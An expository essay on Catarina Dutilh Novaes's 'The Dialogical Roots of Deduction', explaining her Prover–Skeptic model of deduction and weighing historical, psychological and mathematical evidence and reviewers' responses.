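# Catarina Dutilh Novaes's "The Dialogical Roots of Deduction" and machine reasoning

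## How does the Prover–Skeptic model explain deduction?

Deduction is reasoning in which the premises, if true, guarantee the conclusion. Mathematicians use it to prove theorems, and since Euclid and Aristotle it has also served as a model of rigorous inquiry in science and philosophy. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (published online in December 2020 and in print in 2021), the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that deduction, which people often picture as one person working out what must follow from what she knows, is at root a dialogue. One participant, the Prover, tries to establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises. The other, the Skeptic, grants the premises and then tests each step.

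Dutilh Novaes was a professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam when "The Dialogical Roots of Deduction" came out, and had already written on medieval logic and formal languages. The book draws on philosophy, the history of logic, psychology and the working habits of mathematicians. She describes its argument as an inference to the best explanation. Each body of evidence gives only limited support on its own, and the case rests on how much of the evidence the dialogue hypothesis explains together. She also accepts that deduction has picked up features over the centuries that are unrelated to dialogue.

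### Three features of a deductive argument

In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog, then Fido must be an animal. Induction and abduction don't guarantee their conclusions. Someone who has met fifty dogs that all barked has good reason to expect the next one to bark, but it may be mute. Abduction infers the best explanation of some facts, as when we see wet streets and infer that it rained, but a burst water main could also be the cause.

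*Necessary truth-preservation* sets the Fido argument apart, meaning that no situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Such a situation would be a *counterexample*, and a single counterexample shows that an argument is invalid. Adding premises therefore cannot make a valid argument invalid, a property logicians call monotonicity. If C holds in every situation where A and B hold, it also holds in every situation where A, B and a further premise D hold, because those situations are among the ones already covered.

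Dutilh Novaes adds two features to the requirement that a deduction's premises guarantee its conclusion. One is *perspicuity*, which means that the audience can follow each step and see that it is right. Suppose someone writes down the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and on the next line concludes Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The theorem is a necessary truth, so no situation makes the axioms true and the theorem false. But nobody would accept the argument as a proof, because it doesn't show why the theorem holds.

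The other addition is *belief-bracketing*, which means setting aside whether one believes the premises or the conclusion while judging whether the conclusion follows. If all cows are blue, and everything blue is made of stone, then all cows are made of stone. This deduction is valid, but Dutilh Novaes remarks that people without training in logic tend to react to it with mild indignation. Mathematicians routinely bracket their beliefs. For example, they showed that Catalan's conjecture follows from the abc conjecture without needing a settled view about whether abc is true.

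One might object that only truth-preservation belongs to deduction itself, and that perspicuity merely separates good deductions from bad ones. Dutilh Novaes answers that this is partly a matter of terminology, and that she is interested in what deductions do for the people who use them. Her choice is reasonable, but it means that a valid argument nobody can follow is a defective deduction, whereas on the narrower usage it is a deduction like any other.

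Dutilh Novaes leaves out logical form, a property that many logicians would put first. In her view, valid patterns such as "all A are B, x is an A, so x is a B" help people keep track of validity with less effort, in a limited range of cases. She rejects the familiar view that an argument is valid because it fits such a pattern.

### Earlier dialogue games

The idea of treating logic as a game for two predates Dutilh Novaes. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed *dialogical logic*, in which a Proponent states a thesis and an Opponent attacks it, under fixed rules for attacking and defending each kind of statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) includes a short game for the thesis "if p and q, then p". The Opponent attacks by stating "p and q". The Proponent asks for the left half of that statement, and the Opponent has to supply p. The Proponent can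 then state p too, and wins because the Opponent has no moves left. The Proponent could not have stated p earlier, because the rules let the Proponent use a basic statement only after the Opponent has made it.

A thesis is valid only when the Proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan that leads to victory whatever the Opponent does. Winning one game is not enough, since the Opponent may have played badly. For example, if the thesis is "p, and if p then p", an Opponent who attacks the second half will lose, but one who attacks the first half wins at once, because the Proponent is not yet allowed to state p. Jaakko Hintikka's *game-theoretical semantics* takes the same approach to words such as "and" and "or". It differs from Lorenzen's approach in how it handles basic statements, where Hintikka's players appeal to whether a statement is true and Lorenzen's appeal to what the Opponent has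 already conceded.

Dutilh Novaes keeps the idea that a valid argument corresponds to a winning strategy, but she thinks that neither Lorenzen's nor Hintikka's game gives a satisfactory philosophical account of deduction. Mendonça (2021), in *Book Review*, sets out two reasons. First, both games are purely adversarial and one player's victory settles validity, whereas Dutilh Novaes thinks that real deductive practice is also cooperative. Second, neither Lorenzen nor Hintikka adequately explains why anyone would play, or what a person gains by winning a logical game. The logician Wilfrid Hodges had pressed this second challenge under the name of the "Dawkins question".

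The charge that Lorenzen's games are purely adversarial is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges holds that some attacks in these games in effect help the other player, and other logicians have pointed out that rivals within a game can share a goal beyond it, such as finding out the truth. Even if they are right, the Dawkins question remains, because a rule that happens to help a rival does not give either player a reason to play.

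Dutilh Novaes (2020) acknowledges in *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* that the Prover–Skeptic game owes most to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, though she modifies what she takes from him. Lakatos wrote *Proofs and Refutations* as a classroom conversation in which a teacher offers a proof of a theorem about polyhedra and the pupils look for solids that break it. Their counterexamples show that the teacher's argument fails, and they also lead the class to a better theorem and a better proof.

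### The rules of the Prover–Skeptic game

The names Prover and Skeptic come from computer science. In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, a blog post that laid out the game several years before the book, Dutilh Novaes (2015) traces them to 2006 work by Morten Sørensen and Paweł Urzyczyn.

In the Prover–Skeptic game, the Prover does most of the work. The Prover starts by asking the Skeptic to grant certain premises, which the Skeptic accepts only for the purposes of the game. The Prover then works towards the conclusion one statement at a time, where each statement is supposed to follow from what the Skeptic has granted. The Prover may also ask for extra premises along the way. At each step, the Skeptic can accept the statement, offer a counterexample if it does not follow, or ask why it follows if the connection is unclear.

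The Prover succeeds by reaching the conclusion through steps that have no counterexamples and leave the Skeptic with no reasonable request for clarification. The Skeptic's criterion for success is less settled. In the 2015 version, a Skeptic who finds a counterexample wins. In the book, Mendonça reports, the Skeptic does not win when the Prover loses, and is willing to accept the conclusion, though not unconditionally. The later rule fits the Dawkins question better because it does not give the Skeptic a motive to obstruct by rewarding every failed proof, and a Skeptic who wants to know whether the conclusion follows still has a reason to play.

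A small specimen shows how requests for reasons come to an end. The logician Rohan French, in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, imagines two students arguing over whether "if p then r" follows from "if p then q" and "if q then r". The Skeptic grants both premises, adds p, and asks how to get r. Given q, the Prover replies, r follows from the second premise. But why grant q? Because it follows from p and the first premise. And why grant p? Because the Skeptic has already done so. There the questions stop, since French's rules forbid the Skeptic to challenge a claim that merely repeats what is already granted. (French goes on to use the game in defence of logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic is correct.)

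Dutilh Novaes calls Prover–Skeptic dialogues semi-adversarial. The Prover tries to establish the conclusion, while the Skeptic tries to stop any step that does not hold. At a higher level, they share the goal of finding out what follows from the premises and, if possible, why. Dutilh Novaes compares them to the prosecution and defence in an adversarial court, which rests on the presumption that justice is best served when each side does its job as well as it can.

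The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *The Pragmatist Roots and Some Expressivist Extensions*, has argued that any workable practice of reasoning needs two roles like these. He borrows an example from Huw Price. Suppose people could give reasons for claims but never against them. Someone going to the kitchen to find Fred hears that Fred is in the garden, agrees, and carries on to the kitchen, believing that Fred is there as well. No claim would ever rule out another. If people could only give reasons against claims, nobody could ever earn the right to one. Brandom's argument supports a division between defending and challenging, but not the Skeptic's particular moves. To make the argument, he sets aside the granting of premises and the use of counterexamples.

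### Two arguments about even numbers

Let m and n be whole numbers. The Prover wants to show that if both are even, so is their sum, and asks the Skeptic to grant that m and n are even. The Skeptic does. An even number is twice some whole number, the Prover continues, so m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, and therefore

m + n = 2a + 2b.

From this the Prover concludes that m + n is even. The Skeptic can think of no counterexample but does not see the connection, and asks why. The Prover fills the gap:

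2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

Since a + b is a whole number, m + n is twice a whole number. It is therefore even by definition, and the Skeptic has no further questions.

The Prover then turns to products. The Skeptic grants that mn is even, and the Prover concludes that m and n are both even. This time the Skeptic has a counterexample, 2 × 3 = 6, where the product is even but 3 is odd. The Prover cannot rescue the argument by pointing out that the conclusion holds for 2 × 4, 4 × 6 and 6 × 10. Those cases might encourage someone reasoning inductively, but a deduction fails if even one pair of numbers makes the premise true and the conclusion false.

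The Prover can still rescue something, much as Lakatos's class does. Perhaps an even product guarantees only that *at least one* of the two numbers is even. Suppose that neither is, so that m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. Then

mn = 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1 = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1,

which is odd, and the Skeptic has granted that mn is even. So at least one of the numbers must be even after all. The Skeptic's objection defeated the Prover's claim and also showed exactly where it was too strong, which is hard to describe as a simple loss for one side.

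### Where the three features come from

In the game, a single pair of numbers can defeat an argument that works for many others, because the Skeptic is allowed to offer counterexamples. If a step fails in even one situation, some Skeptic could cite that situation. A Prover who wants to succeed against every possible Skeptic, including one who knows far more than the Prover does, must therefore use only steps that never fail. The step from 2a + 2b to 2(a + b) is safe in this sense. It still holds if the Skeptic adds that m is a multiple of 7, or that n is larger than m. On this account, deductive steps must necessarily preserve truth because of the adversarial side of the game.

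The Prover–Skeptic model explains why people would come to insist on necessity when a high probability serves them well enough elsewhere, but not whether that necessity is a fact about meanings, about the world or about logic alone. Peregrin (2022), in *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, a review of the book, notes that Dutilh Novaes reaches no unambiguous answer on this question and doubts that anyone will find a fully convincing one.

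Dutilh Novaes concludes that purely adversarial considerations cannot account for perspicuity. The Prover's step from "m + n = 2a + 2b" to "m + n is even" had no counterexamples even before the Skeptic asked why it held. A Prover who cared only about winning would have no reason to break the step down further, and would do best to go straight from the premises to the conclusion, as in the one-line proof of Fermat's last theorem. But the Prover also wants to persuade the Skeptic and show why the conclusion holds, and the Skeptic helps by pointing out where the explanation needs more detail.

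A wish to cause delay could explain why a Skeptic asks "why?", but not why the Skeptic ever stops. A Skeptic who only wanted to obstruct could demand a reason for every reason, and no proof would ever finish. French therefore includes in the Skeptic's job indicating what would settle the doubt, rather than just refusing obstinately. How soon the questions stop depends on who is asking. A professional mathematician would have accepted the Prover's first version, while a child might want to know why 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b). For the same reason, proofs in journals are denser than proofs in introductory textbooks.

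Belief-bracketing comes from the opening move. A Skeptic who knows that m is 7 can still grant, for the sake of argument, that m is even, and then judge whether the rest follows. Assuming something one believes to be false is odd in isolation but ordinary in a debate, where it lets each participant draw out the consequences of what the other accepts without accepting it too. The search for counterexamples also requires setting beliefs aside. To find 2 × 3, the Skeptic had to look among the cases in which the Prover's premise is true, whatever the Skeptic thought about the actual m and n. Peregrin connects this feature with the ability to take up a perspective other than one's own.

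The Skeptic's two kinds of challenge also bear on an old dispute about what "follows from" means. Proof theorists explain it by the rules that lead from premises to conclusion, while model theorists explain it by the absence of any structure in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Mendonça reports that Dutilh Novaes considers this a false dilemma. On her account, a Skeptic needs both proof theory, which describes the norms for answering "why does this follow?", and model theory, which describes the norms for searching for counterexamples.

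### The silent Skeptic

An obvious difficulty for the Prover–Skeptic model is that most proofs are not conversations. A printed proof contains only the Prover's side, and a mathematician can deduce things without speaking to anyone.

Dutilh Novaes explains solitary deduction through *internalization*: one person comes to play both parts and anticipates the Skeptic's challenges. Written proofs show how this can work. A textbook would probably put the first argument about even numbers in a single line: let m = 2a and n = 2b; then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so m + n is even. The author includes the expression 2(a + b) to answer a question that a reader is expected to ask. Dutilh Novaes writes that the Skeptic has been "silenced" but is "still alive and well", because the demands that a live opponent used to make have become requirements of the deductive method. Every step must withstand counterexamples,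 and the proof must be detailed enough for its intended audience.

Dutilh Novaes draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky to argue that a person who deduces alone carries out in their head a kind of dialogue that takes place between people. For example, someone might suspect that an even product requires two even factors, then try 2 × 3 and drop the idea. They act as Prover when they propose the claim and as Skeptic when they test it.

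French's formal version of the game gives the thesis some technical support. In the simple logic he studies, whose only connective is "if … then", he proves that each claim determines the form of the challenge to it. The Skeptic needs no creativity, so the Prover can easily simulate the Skeptic's part. But French's Skeptic only asks for grounds and never has to produce a counterexample. Some counterexamples, such as 2 × 3, take a moment to find, but finding one to a serious mathematical conjecture can take decades. How well a solitary reasoner can play the Skeptic therefore depends a good deal on whether the Skeptic has to ask for grounds or find counterexamples.

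A reader of the 2015 post objected more generally that a proof is not literally a dialogue, as the silencing of the Skeptic seems to confirm. If the claim is meant loosely, it may mean only that dialogue is a helpful way to think about proofs, which is true of many comparisons and explains little. Dutilh Novaes replied that a proof "is and is not a dialogue". It no longer has two active participants, but it keeps parts that came from dialogue, and she holds that the origins of a practice continue to shape its nature. Her reply depends on this claim about origins. Internalization is more than a comparison if proof grew out of practices such as Greek dialectic, and if people learn to play the Skeptic by first meeting one.

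## What evidence is there that deduction grew out of dialogue?

Judging a practice by its origins is a mistake that philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Chemistry has roots in alchemy, for example, but nobody judges a chemical analysis by alchemical standards. Dutilh Novaes is aware of this danger, and she claims that today's theories and practices of deduction still contain recognisable pieces of older debates. She argues by inference to the best explanation, so one gap does not defeat her case. But a finding supports such an inference only if rival explanations fit it less well, and some of her evidence meets this condition better than the rest.

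### Refutation in Athens

Athenian citizens of the fifth and fourth centuries BCE had unusually many occasions to argue in public. The Assembly voted on wars and laws after hearing speeches, and juries of several hundred citizens decided lawsuits. *Dialectic* existed alongside these long speeches. In *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes (2022) describes it as a verbal bout between a questioner and an answerer in front of an audience. The answerer commits to a thesis. The questioner then asks the answerer to agree to further statements and tries to show that these conflict with the thesis. A successful refutation of this kind is called an *elenchus*.

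Plato's *Meno* contains a mathematical example. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an enslaved boy, who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but after they count, he agrees that this square would cover sixteen square feet, not eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. More questions lead him to the square built on the diagonal of the first. It consists of four triangles, each half the size of the original square, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8 square feet. The boy has to agree to each step before Socrates takes the next.

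The questioner is the forerunner of the Prover, and the answerer, who grants the premises, is closer to the Skeptic. Aristotle's rules for these contests in the *Topics* required a thesis that one could affirm or deny, which ruled out questions like "what is knowledge?", and the answerer had to avoid being refuted for a fixed time. Aristotle also distinguished dialectic from purely competitive argument. He wrote that questioner and answerer have a "common work", and that someone who obstructs it is a poor participant. The Prover–Skeptic game has a very similar mixture of rivalry and cooperation.

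A Socratic elenchus falls short of proof because it shows that the answerer's commitments clash without showing which of them is false. Proof by contradiction goes further. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician supposes that it is, derives an absurdity and rejects the supposition. Dutilh Novaes compares this method with the elenchus, and the comparison helps to explain why students find it so odd. In a debate, one person holds the claim and another refutes it, but the author of a proof has to do both. In an interview with the education researchers Samuele Antonini and Maria Alessandra Mariotti, one student complained that she could no longer tell what was true from what she was pretending was true.

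### Greek mathematics and Aristotle's syllogism

Dutilh Novaes makes a stronger causal claim about mathematics in *Deduction in Mathematics and Dialectic in Ancient Greece* (2020), one of the book's historical chapters. She argues that Athenian debate was "causally instrumental" in the rise of the axiomatic-deductive method, in which mathematicians derive theorems step by step from a few starting assumptions. She relies on the historians G. E. R. Lloyd and Reviel Netz. Lloyd compared Greece with China and found that Greek thinkers typically competed for the approval of their fellow citizens, while Chinese thinkers more often hoped to persuade a ruler. Anyone who had watched clever speakers win bad cases in court had a reason to want arguments that no opponent could resist. Netz studied the wording of Greek proofs. Their small vocabulary and stock phrases reminded him of oral performance,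 though by then the proofs had taken a strict written form. Euclid's word for his postulates, *aitēmata*, also suggests a dialogue, since it means "requests".

It is hard to establish whether debate influenced mathematics or the reverse. Greek mathematicians were proving theorems before Plato wrote his dialogues, and very little mathematics survives from before Euclid, who worked around 300 BCE. Debaters and mathematicians may also have drawn on the same argumentative culture. Greek mathematicians were few and scattered. Archimedes, for example, sent his results from Syracuse to colleagues in Alexandria, so his Skeptics were distant expert readers rather than a crowd in the Assembly.

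Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, which contains the earliest known theory of deduction, gives firmer support. He defines a *syllogismos* as a discourse in which certain things are laid down and something different follows of necessity because of them. Modern logic keeps the necessity and drops most of the rest. "p, therefore p" is valid in modern logic, but Aristotle's definition excludes it because the conclusion has to be different from the premises. The exclusion makes sense in a debate, since a questioner gains nothing by asking the answerer to concede the very point in dispute. The words "because of them" also seem to exclude premises that the conclusion doesn't depend on, and an answerer could fairly complain about questions that had no bearing on the result.

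Aristotle gives almost the same definition in the *Topics*, his handbook for debaters. He also requires a refutation to be a *syllogismos*, as *The Aristotelian elenchus* notes, and to end in the exact contradictory of the opponent's thesis. The theory of deduction and the practice of refutation were therefore closely connected from the start. The definition could also have come from science, because a scientist who wants to explain something also has reason to avoid circular arguments and irrelevant premises. Dutilh Novaes accepts this, and holds that Aristotle's syllogistic came out of dialectic together with an interest in scientific and mathematical demonstration.

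### Debate without a theory of deduction

If debate produced deduction in Greece, one would expect something similar wherever people debated seriously. India is a difficult case. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, a Sanskrit manual from the early centuries CE, gives rules for debate and, like Aristotle, separates honest inquiry from mere wrangling. A standard argument in this tradition runs: there is fire on the hill, because there is smoke; where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; the hill is smoky; so there is fire on it. The argument includes the kitchen to tie the general claim to a case that both sides know, whereas in a Greek syllogism the conclusion only has to follow from the premises.

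Chinese thinkers also practiced disputation, *biàn*, in which the followers of Mozi argued over whether a thing deserves a certain name, such as "ox", and often reasoned by analogy. Dutilh Novaes considers both the Chinese and Indian traditions highly sophisticated but finds no full theory of deduction in their early stages, though she allows that later Indian work may qualify. Lloyd's contrast between persuading citizens and persuading a ruler suggests why China differed from Greece. It explains less about India, where debaters faced live opponents under agreed rules. Debate alone was evidently not enough to produce a theory of deduction, so its emergence in Greece must have depended partly on the kind of debate, or on something else, perhaps mathematics.

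Dutilh Novaes also has to explain why modern logicians rarely think of deduction as dialogue. At medieval universities, where people did think of it that way, masters and students held regular disputations. In one exercise, a respondent accepted a false statement and had to avoid contradicting himself while an opponent questioned him. Early modern philosophers turned instead to the individual mind. Descartes thought syllogisms were better for explaining what one already knew than for discovering anything, and Kant connected logic with the rules of thinking. George Boole, one of the founders of mathematical logic, called his main book *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. As this mental picture of logic spread, the opponent's role was forgotten. The account is plausible, but it makes the dialogue hypothesis harder to test, because traces of debate in a logic book are taken as evidence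 for the hypothesis, while a lack of them can be explained by saying that logicians forgot the dialogue.

### Reasoning alone and in groups

If deduction were simply how the mind works, people should do it well without help. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard gave four short passages to 24 undergraduates with no experience of such tasks. After each passage, the students judged whether a given conclusion necessarily followed, assuming everything in the passage was true. One valid argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds true, but it does not follow from the same premises, because every addictive thing might be an expensive cigarette.

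The students accepted valid arguments 92% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 46% of the time when it was not. For invalid arguments, the figures were 92% and 8%. When logic and belief conflicted, only 27% of the answers were correct. Logic still had some influence, since students accepted unbelievable conclusions much more often when they followed from the premises. The students had trouble with belief-bracketing, which Dutilh Novaes traces to the granting of premises in debate. The result suggests that people have to learn this skill, but it doesn't indicate whether they learn it from dialogue.

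Comparisons of individuals with groups bear more directly on dialogue. They often use the *selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which could fit the rule but never refute it. In effect, they look for confirmation when the task requires them to look for a counterexample, as the Skeptic does.

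In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the Wason selection task to 143 undergraduates, 32 working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals found the answer, compared with 75% of the groups. This gap is probably too large to explain by one member solving the task and telling the others, because if 9% of people can solve it alone, only about 40% of such groups should include anyone who can. That estimate is rough, since only three individuals solved the task, but discussion seems to have led some groups to an answer that no member would have found alone. Later comparisons also found large gains, from 9% to 50% in work by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu and from 20% to 63% in a Japanese replication by Hugo Mercier and colleagues.

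The advantage is smaller and less consistent on syllogisms. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) had 115 Argentine psychology students judge eight syllogisms alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 78% in the groups. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, it rose from 63% to 88%. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, it fell from 51% to 44%, though the drop was not statistically significant. When only one member of a group had been right at the start, the group reached the correct answer 27% of the time.

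In a second experiment, 111 students judged syllogisms about abortion. This time, groups improved on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, from 62% to 75%. Massolo and Traversi tentatively suggest that everyone in the first experiment shared the same factual beliefs, so nobody had a motive to attack a believable conclusion, whereas opinions on abortion differed. This fits the Prover–Skeptic model, in which discussion helps only if someone plays the Skeptic. But 92% of the students in the second experiment supported abortion rights, and about two thirds of the groups had no dissenter. The students also saw the same eight arguments each time, and no comparison group worked alone twice, so practice may explain some of the gains.

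### Learning to play both parts

The psychologist Alexander Luria led a team to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 1931–32, where he tested people with little or no schooling. The Soviet government was reorganising farms and opening schools there at the time, as Khan (2014) recounts in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*. Luria's *The Making of Mind* lists five groups of subjects, from illiterate women and peasants in remote villages to people with some education. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* paraphrases the best-known interview. The interviewer says that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asks what colour the bears there are. The villager replies that he has seen only black bears and does not talk about what he has not seen. People with even a little schooling were much more willing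 to answer from the premises.

Luria took such answers as signs of a different way of thinking. Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner, who obtained similar results in Africa, came to doubt this. Scribner thought that schools teach a special kind of talk in which people reason only from the statements given, and that those who have not learned it answer from experience. The villager would not grant the premises, but his reply shows that he could reason deductively: he speaks only of what he has seen, he has not seen Novaya Zemlya, so he will not speak of it.

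This supports Dutilh Novaes's view that bracketing one's beliefs is a learned practice. But the interview was itself a conversation, and it did not lead the villager to bracket his beliefs. The skill must therefore depend on familiarity with a particular kind of dialogue, in which people grant things for the sake of argument. Pretend play may also teach it. The psychologist Paul Harris, whose work Dutilh Novaes discusses, found that young children can reason from false premises, such as that all cats bark, when the experimenter presents them as make-believe. Children may thus learn to suspend belief before they ever take part in a debate.

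Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Ontogeny of Deductive Reasoning*, draws on Luria's colleague Vygotsky to explain how a social practice becomes a private skill. Vygotsky held that higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. His best-known example is pointing. A baby reaches for a toy it cannot get, and the mother understands that the baby wants the toy and fetches it. Eventually the child makes the same movement on purpose, as a gesture. In deduction, a teacher or classmate asks "why does that follow?" or gives a counterexample. The student learns to answer the question, then to expect it, and finally to ask it when alone.

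The *Moore method*, named after the mathematician Robert Lee Moore, gives students deliberate practice of this sort. They present their own proofs in class, and the other students look for gaps. Students could plausibly internalize the Skeptic this way, but direct evidence would have to follow learners over time and show that those who meet more challenges from others later anticipate more of them when working alone. The group experiments do not show this. In the first of Massolo and Traversi's experiments, students' accuracy when they worked alone again was 76%, not significantly above their initial 71%.

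### Culture or genes?

Dutilh Novaes thinks that humans acquired deduction through culture rather than genetic adaptation. She draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who calls culturally inherited mental mechanisms *cognitive gadgets*. Literacy is the easiest example. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced an instinct for reading, yet practised readers recognise words without effort. A gadget depends on biological foundations, such as memory and attention, but people build it by learning from one another. Deduction looks similar on this view, since it became an explicit method late in history and students acquire it slowly.

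Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, also regard reasoning as social, but propose that it evolved by natural selection because it helped our ancestors to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain why people readily find reasons for their own opinions and are better at spotting faults in other people's opinions than in their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* groups Mercier and Sperber with Dutilh Novaes among those who see reasoning largely as internalized argument.

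Both theories predict that groups will beat individuals, so results on the selection task don't favor either one. Luria's interviews are more relevant. If humans had evolved a specific capacity for strict deduction, one might expect adults to show it with or without schooling, much as they all learn to speak. But Mercier and Sperber's theory concerns reasoning in general. Natural selection could have made humans argumentative, and particular cultures could then have refined argument into proof, which is the only step Dutilh Novaes needs culture to explain.

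### Skeptics in mathematics

Dutilh Novaes argues in *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice* (2020) that working mathematicians also play the two parts. A mathematician who submits a paper is the Prover, and the journal's referees act as Skeptics. By itself this is weak evidence about deduction, because biologists and historians have referees too. But mathematics differs in the kind of objection that counts, since a single bad step stops a proof until someone repairs it, while a biologist's paper can stand despite an exception or two.

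In September 2011 the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that its axioms imply contradictions such as 0 = 1. Almost nobody believed him, but doubting the conclusion did not show which step was wrong. Within days, Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found a faulty step involving a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of numbers. Nelson defended his argument at first, then saw that Tao was right, thanked him and withdrew the claim. Tao and Tausk had stopped Nelson, the Prover, from reaching his conclusion, but he had wanted to know whether arithmetic was consistent and treated the correction as help.

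The dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture went much less smoothly. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It relates c to the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, so c is slightly larger. The conjecture implies that c is only rarely much larger than the product. Mochizuki, who works in Kyoto, posted his proof in 2012 in four papers totaling more than 500 pages. They used his own theory, which few other mathematicians could follow.

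Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in 2018. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had no valid justification. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating some distinct objects as identical. A journal published by his institute accepted the papers in 2020, but many specialists remained unconvinced. Mochizuki, the journal's chief editor, took no part in the decision.

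The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof *transferable* if other experts can convince themselves of the result by reading it, without having to trust the author. Mochizuki's proof was not transferable for most number theorists, and perspicuity explains why that mattered even to those who thought he might be right. The Prover–Skeptic model is less helpful for settling the dispute, because it requires the Prover to answer reasonable requests for clarification. Scholze and Stix thought they had made such a request, while Mochizuki thought they did not yet understand what they were asking about.

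## What have logicians and argumentation theorists made of the account?

Reviewers received the book warmly. It won Dutilh Novaes the Lakatos Award, a philosophy of science prize named after Imre Lakatos, whose classroom dialogue shaped her game. In *Mind* (2023), the logician Greg Restall recommended the book to anyone interested in what people do when they reason together. In *Deduction as a dialogical device*, Stovall praised it for combining separate literatures.

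Peregrin found only one of Dutilh Novaes's arguments less convincing, her case against Mercier and Sperber, who hold that reasoning evolved as a tool of persuasion. He thinks she credits them with the view that natural selection gave humans a capacity for "Socratic" argument, an impartial search for truth. He reads them as saying that selection produced something closer to a defence lawyer's skill, with which people defend their own positions at any cost and look for flaws in other people's defences. On this view, impartial inquiry arises only when two people turn these abilities on each other. If he is right, neither side regards deduction as a genetic adaptation, and the disagreement is smaller than the book suggests.

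### Old layers and present practice

Even if Greek debate produced deduction, it would not follow that deduction is still a kind of dialogue. Inferring what deduction is now from how it began would be the genetic fallacy.

Dutilh Novaes's reply relies on a method she calls *conceptual genealogy*. In a passage Stovall quotes, she describes concepts as having layers, with new meanings accumulating while traces of the old ones remain. Mendonça explains that, in Dutilh Novaes's view, the later picture of logic as the laws of thought was laid over the dialogical one without destroying it.

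This shows that an old layer can survive, but whether a particular one has survived depends on what people do now. Perspicuity has survived, since mathematicians still add lines to proofs for readers who might ask why a step holds. Modern logicians dropped Aristotle's ban on "p, therefore p", and deduction continued without it. Mendonça also takes the experiments on group reasoning as confirmation that the dialogical layer persists. Those experiments do concern the present, but groups usually beat lone solvers at crosswords too, so a group advantage alone doesn't show that an activity is dialogical.

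Brandom supports the account without relying on history. He argues that every workable practice of reasoning needs people to defend claims and to challenge them. If so, the two roles belong to reasoning in general, not only to the tradition that began in Athens. He recognises a possible tension with Dutilh Novaes's view that deductive proof is the contingent product of one tradition. He answers that a particular tradition produced proof, but proof makes explicit something that all reasoning contains. Mendonça sees more of a conflict. Brandom treats implication as basic to what words mean, so anyone who can speak must already grasp some implications, whereas Dutilh Novaes denies that any logical structure underlies ordinary talk. Brandom's answer works only if the implications that every speaker grasps are looser than deductive ones.

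### What the Skeptic has to know

In her 2015 summary, Dutilh Novaes wrote that the Skeptic offers a counterexample when a step is "not really necessarily truth-preserving". This wording leaves the account open to a charge of circularity, because the game cannot explain what validity is if the Skeptic has to know which steps are valid before making a move.

The charge fails in simple cases. To reject the claim that an even product requires two even factors, the Skeptic only had to notice that 2 × 3 is even and 3 is not, which a child who has never heard of validity can do. The Skeptic needs to recognise a particular case where a premise is true and a conclusion false, and validity can then be explained as the absence of such cases.

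Whether an argument has a counterexample is harder to answer when people disagree about which cases count. In one of Brandom's examples, someone learns that Pittsburgh lies south of Montreal and infers that Montreal lies north of Pittsburgh. There is no counterexample if the words keep their usual meanings. But if the Skeptic may reinterpret "north" to mean "west", the premise stays true and the conclusion becomes false. Logicians who define validity by form allow such reinterpretation for every word except logical ones such as "and" and "if", so for them the argument is invalid as it stands. Dutilh Novaes rejects that definition, which suggests that her Skeptic may not reinterpret "north". She then needs some account of what the Skeptic may vary, and that account will determine much of what counts as valid. Brandom observes that she does not explicitly address the related question of how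 to distinguish logical words from other words.

Checking a counterexample can also require deduction. For some two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other postulates. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami described models of a geometry in which the other postulates hold but the parallel postulate fails. Showing that the others hold requires a proof, so a Skeptic who offers such a model has to take on the Prover's role temporarily.

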